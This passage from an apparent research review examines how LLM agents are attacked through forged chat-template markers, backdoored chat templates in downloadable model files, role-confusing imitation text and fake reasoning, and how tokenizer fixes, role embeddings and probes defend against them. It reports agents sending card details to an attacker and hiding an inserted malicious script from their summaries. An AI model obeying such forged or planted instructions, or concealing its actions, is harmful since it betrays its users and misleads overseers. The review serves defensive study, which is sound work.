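| Vector at each marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
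| Another reserved token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| The most similar ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| Average of the marker's ordinary pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| For comparison: markers split into ordinary tokens | 39.8% | 78.2% |

Replacing the marker's vector with that of a reserved token with an entirely different function kept the attack at or near full strength on both models. The models therefore seem to respond more to something reserved vectors share than to one particular marker. The vector of the most similar ordinary token worked as well as the original on Llama-3.1, but no better than splitting the marker on Qwen3-8B, so similarity isn't always enough.

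This authority comes largely from instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which the model learns to hold conversations. Zhan and colleagues compared three models with the versions that existed before that stage. Those early versions can't reliably finish a tool call, so the researchers measured the margin

M = score of the attacker's tool − score of the user's tool,

using the scores (logits) that the model turns into probabilities. Adding 1 to M multiplies the odds in favour of the attacker's tool by e, about 2.7. They then took the difference in M between the matched control and the split version.

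| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

Only the tuned versions favoured the reserved marker, and all of them did. The +0.68 for Qwen3-8B roughly doubles the odds, while the +7.82 for the smallest model multiplies them by about 2,500. Zhan and colleagues explain that reserved markers appear in post-training only where a real message begins, so their vectors come to signal that new instructions are starting. A forged marker with the same vector carries the same signal.

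The model therefore learns the most basic cue in the privilege hierarchy from post-training data, which outsiders can sometimes influence. Poisoned examples might give an ordinary token the same authority, although these experiments didn't test this.

### Why filtering by name is incomplete

StruQ's filter deletes reserved markers from untrusted text, and many applications similarly filter out a list of forbidden strings. These filters stop exact copies, but Chang and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the characters in their forged templates, enough to get past a simple list, and the attack still outperformed the plain injection on all three models they tested. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can also get around the removal of special tokens by substituting ordinary tokens with similar vectors.

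Encoding the markers as ordinary text has the same weakness. Zhan and colleagues used this defence and let an attacker choose among 115 to 133 altered spellings per model. They picked the most successful spelling on practice cases and tested it on new cases. The table shows the attacker's best success rate on harmful actions.

| Model | No defence | Defence, six spellings fixed in advance | Defence, searched spellings |
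|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

On three models, the defence looks strong against fixed spellings, but a modest search for other spellings restores most of the attack success that the defence removed. On all three, the most successful spelling used ordinary tokens with vectors similar to the marker's. A list of names would miss these tokens because they need not look anything like a marker, and adding them to the list would block words that honest documents use. Finding similar vectors directly requires the model's weights, so this search mainly threatens open-weight models.

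Filtering markers by name also damages legitimate text. A support agent may need to read a server log or a programming guide that quotes them. Yang and colleagues wrote 200 small tasks involving such text, such as copying a passage or counting the markers in it. Models got 8.5% right with standard tokenization, 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers, and 59.9% when the markers were tokenized as ordinary text.

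### What the standard option misses

A more basic gap in the Hugging Face option is that it splits only the tokens that a model's configuration lists as special. Agent models also have markers for the start and end of tool calls and tool results, and many configurations register these as ordinary additions to the vocabulary. The option leaves those markers whole without warning, so a web page can still forge the end of one tool result and the start of another.

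Zhan and colleagues surveyed the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers load without custom code. Many of these models share a tokenizer configuration, leaving 67 distinct ones. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option leaves tool-protocol tokens intact, so an attacker can insert them. These tokens include the markers around a model's reasoning. The configurations of Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have this gap, while those of Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss do not.

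Yang and colleagues found similar results in a separate audit of 256 tokenizers. By default, all of them converted marker text in a user message into a reserved token, and with the option on, 56.6% still did so for at least one marker.

On the four models that Zhan and colleagues tested, an attack built only from the overlooked tokens had a success rate 18 to 51 points lower than a forged system message. The reserved tokens still added 9 to 20 points compared with the same text split into ordinary tokens. A developer who had turned the option on would believe they had removed that advantage.

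### When the template itself is hostile

In the attacks described so far, the attacker had to get markers past unmodified software. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, by Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), describes an attacker who edits that software. A chat template is a small program, and GGUF, a popular format for downloadable models, stores it in the same file as the weights. Companies usually release full-size models, and volunteers compress them into the GGUF files that people run on their own machines. Anyone can download such a file, change the template and upload the result.

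Let T(m) be the text that the honest template produces from a conversation m, and let π be the attacker's instruction. The altered template produces

T′(m) = π as a system message, followed by T(m), if the trigger appears in the latest user message;

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise.

The edit has the same form as the exception planted in a poisoned model, but it changes neither the weights nor the training data. It adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may be hundreds of lines long. As with the file path earlier, the trigger can be something the victim is likely to write anyway.

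Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families. In one test, the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the prompt was identical to the honest one, and accuracy barely changed.

They also ran AgentDojo with a hidden instruction to carry out the attacker's task. The attack succeeded 60.9% of the time on Mistral-8B, 68.9% on gpt-oss-20b and 19.2% on Qwen3-8B. Unless the backdoor and trigger were both present, it succeeded at most 0.8% of the time. Qwen3-8B's rate was lower because it often kept working on the user's task or ran out of tokens while still reasoning, not because it was more cautious. A defence that puts delimiters around tool results made no measurable difference, because the instruction was never in a tool result.

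In a trial with a shopping agent, the trigger was wording that appears on any checkout form. In all four runs, the agent sent the fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. A coding agent with an altered template added a malicious script to a web application in all five runs and did not mention the script in its summary.

A privilege hierarchy offers no protection against forged tokens, because an instruction marked with them has the same authority as a real system message. A model that ranks its inputs perfectly should obey it. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions more faithfully tend to be easier to exploit this way, but did not establish that one causes the other. Among the Llama models, accuracy under attack was 19.2% for the 1-billion-parameter version and 0.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

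The researchers also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, and the site's security scans raised no warning. The scanners look for malware and unsafe code, but the template contained only ordinary conditions and text. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face decided that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes an application for running downloaded models, replied that users are responsible for the models they trust. The researchers removed their uploads, so the experiment gives no estimate of how many people a real attacker would reach.

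### What a serving team can check

An altered template is easier to find than a poisoned weight because it is readable text. A team can extract the template from a downloaded file and compare it line by line with the original developer's published version. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. The check also flags harmless changes, and many organisations customise their templates, so someone has to read the differences. That may be manageable, because the researchers counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for reviewers to approve the common ones once. An automatic search for suspicious patterns could also help, though a careful attacker can disguise the code.

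Developers can test the tokenizer by putting every marker the template uses, including those for tools and reasoning, into a user message and a tool result, and checking the resulting token IDs. The IDs are needed because a marker looks the same in the text whether it was encoded as a special token or as ordinary text tokens. Logs kept for investigating attacks should record the IDs for the same reason.

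If reserved numbers appear, the remedy is to encode untrusted text separately, with a copy of the tokenizer that can't produce them. Zhan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues built such encoders independently. Yang and colleagues state the goal as

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t,

where E(t) is the set of tokens that the encoder produces from t, and C is the set of reserved tokens in the template. This is a guarantee about software and doesn't depend on what the model has learned. In 16,415 altered versions of the markers, standard tokenization produced a reserved token 27.3% of the time, the Hugging Face option 5.1% and the new encoder never.

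The protection fails if the server joins the separately encoded pieces back into text and tokenizes the whole prompt again, because the forged markers then turn back into reserved tokens. Another obvious shortcut, calling the tokenizer's inner component directly, passes a test on marker strings but loses emoji and some accents. A correct implementation altered no tokens in 545 ordinary tool results from AgentDojo, and agents completed about as many tasks as before.

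A customer of a hosted model can't run most of these checks and has to rely on the provider. The guarantee also fails if an application accepts token IDs from outside, or if it puts a third party's text under the wrong role.

### What correct tokenization leaves open

Correct tokenization does not change the model's weights, so a memorised command like the one in the file-path attack would still run without a forged marker. It also does not stop an injection that gets the model to comply through persuasive plain language.

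Encoding forged markers as ordinary text can even make one attack work better. In tests by Yang and colleagues, forged system messages succeeded an average of 46.9% of the time across the five models when the markers were reserved tokens, and 68.0% when the same characters were ordinary text. With ordinary tokens, the forged text stays inside the user's own message, and some models followed it more often there.

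ASIDE, a method that gives instructions and data different vectors throughout, did much better. In the same paper, each of four attacks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against a model trained this way, with either tokenization. The model's accuracy on ordinary tasks was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for a similar model without ASIDE. In principle, the method should also weaken ordinary tokens that resemble a marker, because they would also get data vectors. However, the four attacks were fixed and did not search for such tokens.

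Most deployed models have no such separation, and an attacker can still write text that looks like a marker. Edelman and colleagues forged user messages with such text, assuming the tokenizer keeps reserved tokens out of message content.

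## Why do models obey text that only resembles a trusted role?

If the tokenizer works correctly and outsiders can't produce reserved tokens, the nearest reserved marker before any text gives its true role. Models still mistake imitations for the real thing because, in their training data, a text's label, position and style all indicate the same role. In a normal conversation, the system message comes first, the user writes short requests in plain language, and tools return web pages or structured records. A model that recognised users by their style would give the same responses as one that used the labels, so the two would score equally in training.

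The two models behave differently only when the cues conflict, for example when someone puts a sentence that sounds like the user into a web page. The model that relies on style then treats that sentence as if it came from a role other than its labelled one, an error called role confusion.

### Shortcuts in role learning

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out a flaw in the usual tests of a privilege hierarchy. Malicious instructions appear only in low-ranked inputs, in both training and testing, so a model can pass by recognising malicious wording regardless of the role it appears in.

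To check for this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on conflicts between roles, following the recipe in OpenAI's original instruction hierarchy paper. In their test, the system message included a rule to refuse certain requests, such as personal investment advice. They then added an instruction to ignore that rule, in either the user's message or the system message. A model that tracked roles would refuse more often when the added instruction came from the user. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when it came from the user and 74% when it came from the system message. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to who wrote the instruction. Some of these refusals may be plain caution, since it is odd for a system message to set a rule and then cancel it.

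In their main experiment, they left attacks out of the training data so that the model could not memorise them. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read as either data or an instruction. In one, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text asks what would happen if humans could live forever, so the right response is "Hypothetical".

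The trained model resisted attacks better, but it had learned to rely on the type of task. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its output hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 33% to 96% on a test where attackers try to extract the system message, and from 33% to 72% on one where they try to force a false "access granted".

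The retrained model used a different shortcut, closeness to the start of the text. Real system messages often open with general remarks before the main instruction. On a simple password-checking task, adding such remarks cut the model's accuracy from 100% to below 50%. Empty filler also made the model fail, as did changing only the numbers that encode each token's position, so the meaning of the remarks was not the cause. The model seemed to give special authority to the first few tokens and to treat everything after them, including the main instruction and the attack, as equally authoritative. SecAlign made a similar mistake by ignoring whichever instruction came last.

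Wang and colleagues suspect that role markers are too weak a signal. Pretraining text contains few of them, but pretrained models are already very good at identifying the first tokens of a text. New training examples can remove each shortcut once someone discovers it, but the model may then learn another.

### What role probes measure

A model that obeys an injection may have mistaken its source, or it may have recognised the source and obeyed anyway, and its behaviour doesn't show which. To find out, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used linear probes. These are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token.

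A probe trained on normal conversations would be no use here, since it could learn style instead of the label. Ye and colleagues therefore took passages of web text and wrapped each one in five different labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words are the same in all five copies, so the probe can learn only how the label changes the activations. If hₜ stands for the activations at token t, the probe's output for the user role is

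Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ),

and the outputs for the other roles have the same form.

Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. It gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct labels, and 83% without any labels. When they put the whole conversation inside a single user message, that probability was still 85% and the probability of being user text (Userness) was only 2%, so style outweighed the label. They found the same pattern in 200 real conversations on four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they relabelled users' messages as tool results, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%. It would have dropped to about zero if the label determined the score.

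Ye and colleagues also tested whether this confusion leads to successful attacks. Models that reason before answering have a separate role for that reasoning, and they normally act on its conclusions. The researchers added imitation reasoning to harmful requests, with arguments for complying. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of the plain requests or standard jailbreaks. With the imitation reasoning, o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models complied more than 80% of the time, and the GPT-5 family complied between 17% and 52% of the time.

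When another model rewrote the imitation reasoning to remove the target model's characteristic phrasing but keep the argument, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Persuasiveness seems to matter little, so a less persuasive argument probably doesn't explain the drop. Absurd arguments, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% compared with 63%). The probe's estimated probability that the text was the model's reasoning also fell, from 79% for the imitation to 29% for the rewritten version. Its estimate for genuine reasoning was 68%, lower than for the imitation.

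In the experiment most relevant to tool-using agents, Ye and colleagues hid a command in a web page that the agent had to summarise. The command told the agent to upload a file of secrets. They kept the command fixed and wrote 212 different wrappers for it, some of which stated that the text came from the user. They then sorted 1,000 attempts by the average Userness of the command. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. Wrappers that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Even among those wrappers, attacks succeeded more often when Userness was higher.

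This is good evidence that role confusion contributes to prompt injection, but the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. Edelman and colleagues built probes the same way and found them much less reliable at detecting attacks than probes trained on whole conversations. The agent experiment also shows only a correlation, since a wrapper could raise Userness and make the command more convincing for separate reasons.

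Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections by memorising known attacks rather than by recognising roles. They add that with this kind of defence, a model that learns to distrust text resembling its own reasoning must also distrust its real reasoning. The conclusion about memorisation may be too strong for the best-trained models. SecPO held up fairly well against attack methods absent from its training, which is hard to explain by memorisation alone.

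### Forged conversations and frontier models

Style is only one of the cues an attacker can imitate. Edelman and colleagues combined imitated style with imitation markers, which reached the models as ordinary text. Their injection continues the conversation inside a tool result, with a fake assistant reply followed by a fake user message that asks for the attacker's task.

They ran this attack on the office tasks in AgentDojo, testing each model on more than a hundred random pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task. As a control, they had the real user ask for the attacker's task. The ratio in the table is the injection rate divided by the control rate.

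| Model | Ratio | Forged user asks | Real user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

Four of the six models carried out the forged request about as often as the real one. (The figure above 100% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error.) The models refused many of these tasks, but mostly because of the task itself, since they also refused them when the real user asked.

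The setup favoured the attacker, who could insert any text into a tool result without the software altering it. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML, a data format that changes some of the characters an attacker might use. With YAML, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 86.6%, but the attack failed against Claude Opus 5. With JSON, which escapes line breaks and quotation marks, the attack worked against both models, with ratios of 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. Output formatting can therefore stop a particular forgery, but developers can't rely on it.

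Models differ in whether content or structure misleads them more. Edelman and colleagues showed models a conversation and asked whether a snippet of it came from a tool. In some conversations, they had merged several real messages into one, so the content pointed to the wrong role. In others, they filled the messages with random web text and added fake markers, so only the structure was misleading. Content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake structure did. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content than by structure. The results depend on how the question is worded, so they are only a rough guide to each model's weaknesses, but they count against the idea that models judge roles by style alone.

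### Why training against one imitation leaves the other

Developers can train a model to ignore text that merely sounds like the user. Edelman and colleagues show why this may leave it open to fake markers. They designed a small two-layer transformer by hand, in which the second layer decides where to read the sender's role. It gives each earlier position j a score,

S(j) = κj + β[n(j) + r(j) + η f(j)],

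and reads the role from the position with the highest score. Here n(j) is 1 if the token is a role name such as "user" and 0 otherwise. The values r(j) and f(j) are close to 1 if the token just before it is a real marker or a fake one, respectively. The constant κ favours recent positions, β sets the weight of the other cues, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how much a fake marker counts.

The network always finds the true role when η = 0 and accepts a forged one when η = 1. But if the training data contains no fake markers, f(j) is 0 everywhere and η drops out of the formula. The network then produces the same output for every value of η, so nothing in training can push η towards 0. Hierarchy training on clean data can miss a backdoor in the same way, because the data never contains the backdoor's trigger.

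The formula shows that both solutions fit the data, but it can't predict which one training will find. Edelman and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on artificial conversations, in which users and tools draw their words from different distributions. The training had three stages:

- In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no markers and 10% had ordinary-text ones.
- Instruction tuning used real reserved markers, and content and label always agreed.
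- In adversarial training, half of the conversations contained a message whose words came from the wrong role's distribution, and the model had to respond according to the label.

After instruction tuning, the models identified roles by content. Fake markers had no effect, but the models mistook a tool message for a user's when it used a user's vocabulary. Adversarial training fixed that weakness but made the models vulnerable to fake markers, because they now relied on the most recent role name after any marker, real or fake. An injection that imitated both content and structure worked before and after adversarial training.

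In a similar test, Edelman and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B who sent a snippet. They fine-tuned one copy of the model against misleading content and another against fake markers, then tested both on injections they had kept out of the training data. The table shows how often each version named the right source.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against fake markers |
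|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training against one kind of imitation barely helped with the other. The original model already failed every injection, so this test can't show whether content training made it rely more on structure, as content training did in the small models. Edelman and colleagues accept that developers may eventually eliminate this attack by adding such examples to their training data, but they worry that the model still wouldn't have learned the reliable rule, so a new kind of imitation could fool it.

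### How much do ordinary-text markers matter?

These results seem to conflict with Zhan and colleagues' finding that, on most of the open models they tested, forged markers become much less effective when the tokenizer splits them. Forgeries made entirely of ordinary text worked almost as well as real requests on several commercial models.

The two experiments measure different things. Zhan and colleagues compared two encodings of the same attack, while Edelman and colleagues compared a forged request with a real one. A reserved token can make a forgery much stronger even if the forgery could succeed without one.

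The two attacks also used different forgeries. The attack on the open models used one fixed block for each model family, which interrupted the tool result with a new system message. The attack on the commercial models imitated a whole exchange, so both content and structure suggested that the text came from the user. Results from a fixed block understate how effective ordinary text can be, since a search over other spellings recovered most of the lost attack success.

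The models may matter as well. Newer commercial models may be good at recognising a forged message from its characters alone, as Qwen3-8B is. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the reserved token made more difference on Qwen3-32B than on Qwen3-8B. Nobody appears to have tried both forgeries on the same models, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes. Splitting the markers is still worthwhile, but it can't be the only protection.

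### Giving every token a label

A chat template marks a role only at the edges of a message. Several proposed repairs mark the role at every token or every position. Software sets these labels according to where the text came from, so an attacker can't change them by writing different text, but the model still has to learn what they mean. Another proposal is to leave the model unchanged and monitor it for signs of role confusion while it runs. The table compares five repairs.

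| Repair | What software fixes | What is still learned | Tested on forged markers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment embeddings (ISE) | Which role each token belongs to | A vector for each role and the response to it | Only on imitation text headers |
| Rotation (ASIDE) | Which tokens it rotates | The response to rotated tokens | Yes, with a few fixed attacks |
| Gaps in position numbers | Where the numbering jumps | The response to the jump | No |
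| Separate streams | Which stream each message enters | How much authority each stream has | No |
| Role probes | The true label and the action after an alarm | The activations and the probe that reads them | Yes, as ordinary text |

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, propose the simplest change. A model normally turns token x into a vector E(x). ISE adds a second vector for the token's role h,

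v = E(x) + S(h),

where h is 0 for system, 1 for user, 2 for data and 3 for the model's output. Training adjusts the four role vectors along with the rest of the model.

Wu and colleagues tested ISE on Llama-2-13B, which they first trained on clean data with reserved markers. An injection containing a fake response and a new instruction succeeded 93% of the time without ISE and 60% with it. Imitation role headers with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling succeeded about 90% to 94% of the time without ISE and 49% to 73% with it. When the training data included simulated injections, the model resisted almost all of these attacks with or without ISE, so ISE could add little.

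An automated attack, in which GPT-4o kept rewriting the injection, was harder to stop. On a Llama-3-8B model with hierarchy training, ISE lowered the attack's success rate only from 35% to 30%. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues deliberately gave the data tokens the user's role vector. The rate at which the model resisted injections then fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. The model had learned to use the role vector, but it also relied heavily on other cues.

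### ASIDE's rotation

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a fixed operation in place of a learned role vector. Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors. For data tokens, software takes the numbers in the vector two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …).

For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which has the same length and is perpendicular to the original, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation therefore preserves everything the vector encodes about the word, while changing its direction as much as possible without pointing it even partly the opposite way. Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on Qwen3-8B, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

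The ASIDE paper tested six models fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data, without any simulated attacks. Compared with the same models without the rotation, ASIDE lowered the average success rate of injections from 14.7% to 4.9% in text such as emails and web pages, and from 15.3% to 8.8% in code. On two sets of attacks from the StruQ paper, it lowered the rates from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. ISE made almost no difference on average in these tests. One likely reason is that ISE's label fades inside the model. With either method, a probe could perfectly separate instruction tokens from data tokens at the first layer, but in later layers its accuracy with ISE fell to roughly that of a standard model.

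Zverev and colleagues confirmed that the rotation itself made the model less likely to follow injected instructions. When they gave an injected instruction unrotated vectors and changed nothing else, the model followed it almost twice as often. But the model still sometimes followed the instruction when the rotation correctly marked it as data.

If software applies the rotation according to the text's source, it also rotates any reserved token that appears in an email. That could explain ASIDE's good result in the earlier test with forged markers. However, Zverev and colleagues studied only single exchanges in which the application knows which text is data. An agent's conversation is harder to label, because a user may paste an article into a request or ask the agent to follow the steps on a web page.

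### Position gaps and separate streams

Wang and colleagues' own repair adds a gap between the position numbers of the system message and those of the user's message. If the last system token is number k, the first user token is normally number k + 1. They number it k + 1 + d instead and continue from there. The best value of d was 512 for the Llama model and 256 for a Gemma model.

With the original training data, the gap raised the share of extraction attacks that Llama resisted from 33% to 62%. The other tests showed smaller gains, except for one where the score fell from 90% to 85%. Gemma improved from 70% to 92% on extraction attacks and from 37% to 50% on attacks that try to force a false "access granted". The gap also made the models rely less on how close words were to the start of the text. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by at most two points.

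An attacker can't create a gap in the numbering by writing text. But these experiments had only one boundary, between a system message and a user message. A long agent conversation has many boundaries. A gap shows that a new message has started, but the model would still need a marker or another cue to tell whose message it is.

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) proposes a larger change, mainly to let a model read, think and act at the same time. The system message, the user's messages, the model's reasoning and its output each get their own stream of tokens, and attention connects the streams. A forged user message in a tool result would stay in the tool-result stream. Attention still lets it influence the output, so training must teach the model not to obey it. Edelman and colleagues note that the work on ISE, position gaps and separate streams reports better resistance to prompt injection but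 leaves out forged special tokens.

### Using probes as an alarm

Edelman and colleagues' repair relies on the software around the model, which always has the correct role label for each piece of text. If the model's activations suggest that part of a tool result came from the user, the software can raise an alarm before the model acts.

Asking the model where a piece of text came from caught every injection in 1,000 test conversations for each of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. Detection fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen when the injection included a line telling the model to attribute everything to a tool.

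Linear probes caught all of these injections, with or without the added line. Edelman and colleagues trained the probes on fake conversations with correct labels and random tokens for content, so the probes had no style to learn. The software checks every token in a tool result and uses the highest score, so an attacker can't hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless text. In a wider test on both models, the probes could detect more than 99% of the injections without a false alarm. They did better than classifiers trained on actual injections. Anthropic also uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

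The wider test used seven prepared kinds of injection, plus the AgentDojo attack, but an attacker with the model's weights could search for text that makes the model obey while keeping the probe's score low. Such probes also can't detect injections that don't impersonate anyone. For example, the request in the README file to run insecure code as part of a repair didn't need to look as if it came from the user.

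### What poisoned data could do to these repairs

Nobody appears to have tested any of the five repairs on a model with poisoned training data. Labeling each token's role correctly wouldn't rule out a backdoor. Suppose an attacker adds examples to ASIDE's fine-tuning set in which the model obeys instructions in the data when a trigger is next to them. The software would still apply the rotation correctly, but the model would learn to treat rotated text as data only when the trigger is absent.

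ASIDE might offer some protection if the model was poisoned before ASIDE was applied. The model would have learned the trigger from unrotated vectors but would later receive it from a web page as rotated ones, so the exception it learned might not carry over. But the exception could return during fine-tuning, because the model has to learn to read rotated text and may connect the rotated trigger with the old one.

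Whether a role probe can detect a backdoor depends on how the backdoor works inside the model. If the trigger makes the model represent an injected instruction as user text, the probe should catch it. If the model still represents the instruction as tool output but has learned to obey it, the activations match the label and the probe detects nothing wrong. Running role probes on the backdoored StruQ and SecAlign models would show which happens.

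## Does later fine-tuning wear the hierarchy away?

Companies often fine-tune a finished model to suit their own products, and people who download open-weight models do the same. This might weaken the hierarchy even if the training data is harmless. A supplier might also choose data to weaken it, and fine-tuning might activate or remove a behaviour that someone planted earlier.

Few experiments measure the hierarchy itself before and after fine-tuning, and tests of how well a model follows its system message are especially scarce. Researchers know much more about how fine-tuning affects refusals of harmful requests, but a model could stop refusing and still rank its sources correctly, or the reverse.

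### Agents that learn from their users

The most direct evidence concerns OpenClaw, a personal agent that reads files and messages and acts on them. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained it with a program that turns a user's feedback into rewards for reinforcement learning. No attacker influenced the training. A simulated user asked the agent to read a file, email or chat post and do the task it described, then praised the agent for doing so.

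In the later tests, the user asked only for the contents or a summary of a new text. The text ended with an instruction from someone else, such as to create a file or add a colleague to a channel. The table shows how often the agent wrongly carried out these instructions.

| Model | Before training, average of five tasks | After training | Task with the largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2% | 18.5% | 0.0% → 77.5% |
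| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2% | 46.5% | 13.3% → 95.0% |
| Inkling-Small | 3.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% → 15.0% |

After training, attack success rose in eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, stayed the same in six and fell slightly in one. The injected tasks were harmless, so weaker refusals can't explain the rises. On one task, GPT-OSS-120B followed the instruction in a training file 64.7% of the time before training when the user asked it to, and 8.8% of the time when the user did not. After training, it followed the instruction every time in both cases.

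This probably happened because the training data didn't distinguish between doing what a file says when the user asks and doing what any file says. Both rules earn the same reward if the user always asks. The agents learned to act as if permission to follow some files also covered later ones. Real users make more varied requests, and the experiment covered a short series of conversations rather than months of use.

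ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *CyberLLMInstruct*, fine-tuned seven open models on cybersecurity instructions, and Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15. The training data deliberately included malicious material such as phishing and malware, so the result does not show what harmless fine-tuning would do. The test also followed a checklist from the security organisation OWASP that counts a user's own jailbreaks as prompt injection. The drop may therefore reflect lost refusals as much as a weaker hierarchy.

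The hierarchy survived further training in one case. SecAlign models sometimes skip a suspicious sentence even when the user wants the whole text translated. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter SecAlign model more preference training on 754 examples of counting, extraction and translation. On an editing task absent from that training, the model then processed the text properly in 80.6% of cases, up from 43.2%, and still followed fewer than 1% of the injected instructions. However, the new examples dealt directly with instructions inside data, which a company's own fine-tuning set usually would not.

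### What fine-tuning does to refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests and answers, and both models then gave harmful responses more often.

The size of the effect is hard to measure precisely. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of training on a small Llama model and Mistral-7B, after removing all safety-related examples from the data. They ran each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case. But after four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled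 between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also gave different results, because the model picks its words partly at random.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent experiment, which produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by at least ten percentage points. Most runs used LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed.

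The effect depended heavily on the type of data. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After LoRA training on 1,600 examples of general or coding instructions, it complied with 34% to 59%. After the same amount of training on maths problems or medical questions, it complied with at most 1.4%. Not every model followed this pattern, as maths problems raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 percentage points.

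Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, found a far smaller effect when they fine-tuned the same Llama model on the Alpaca data. The average success rate of three automated jailbreaks rose from 18.8% to 20.4%. Legal and cybersecurity data raised it to 21.7%, while two openly harmful datasets raised it to 42.5% and 61.7%. They trained at a quarter of the learning rate that Cao and colleagues used, stopped once the loss reached a set level, and tested optimised jailbreaks instead of plain requests. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so how much Alpaca weakens Llama may depend on the training setup and the type of attack.

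### Do the refusal results apply to the hierarchy?

The hierarchy could plausibly weaken in a similar way, because developers add both behaviours late in training, with similar methods, and both require a model to decline some instructions. A dataset like Alpaca contains thousands of examples of following instructions and almost none of declining them.

But the hierarchy, unlike a refusal, depends on who is asking rather than what they ask for. Every instruction in Alpaca comes from the user, so the data neither supports nor contradicts the rule about instructions from tools. Training on it might leave the rule intact, or it might make the model more willing to follow instructions from anywhere. The OpenClaw results show that the hierarchy can weaken when training conversations contain tool text that the model should obey, but we can't infer from them what happens when the data contains no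 tool text.

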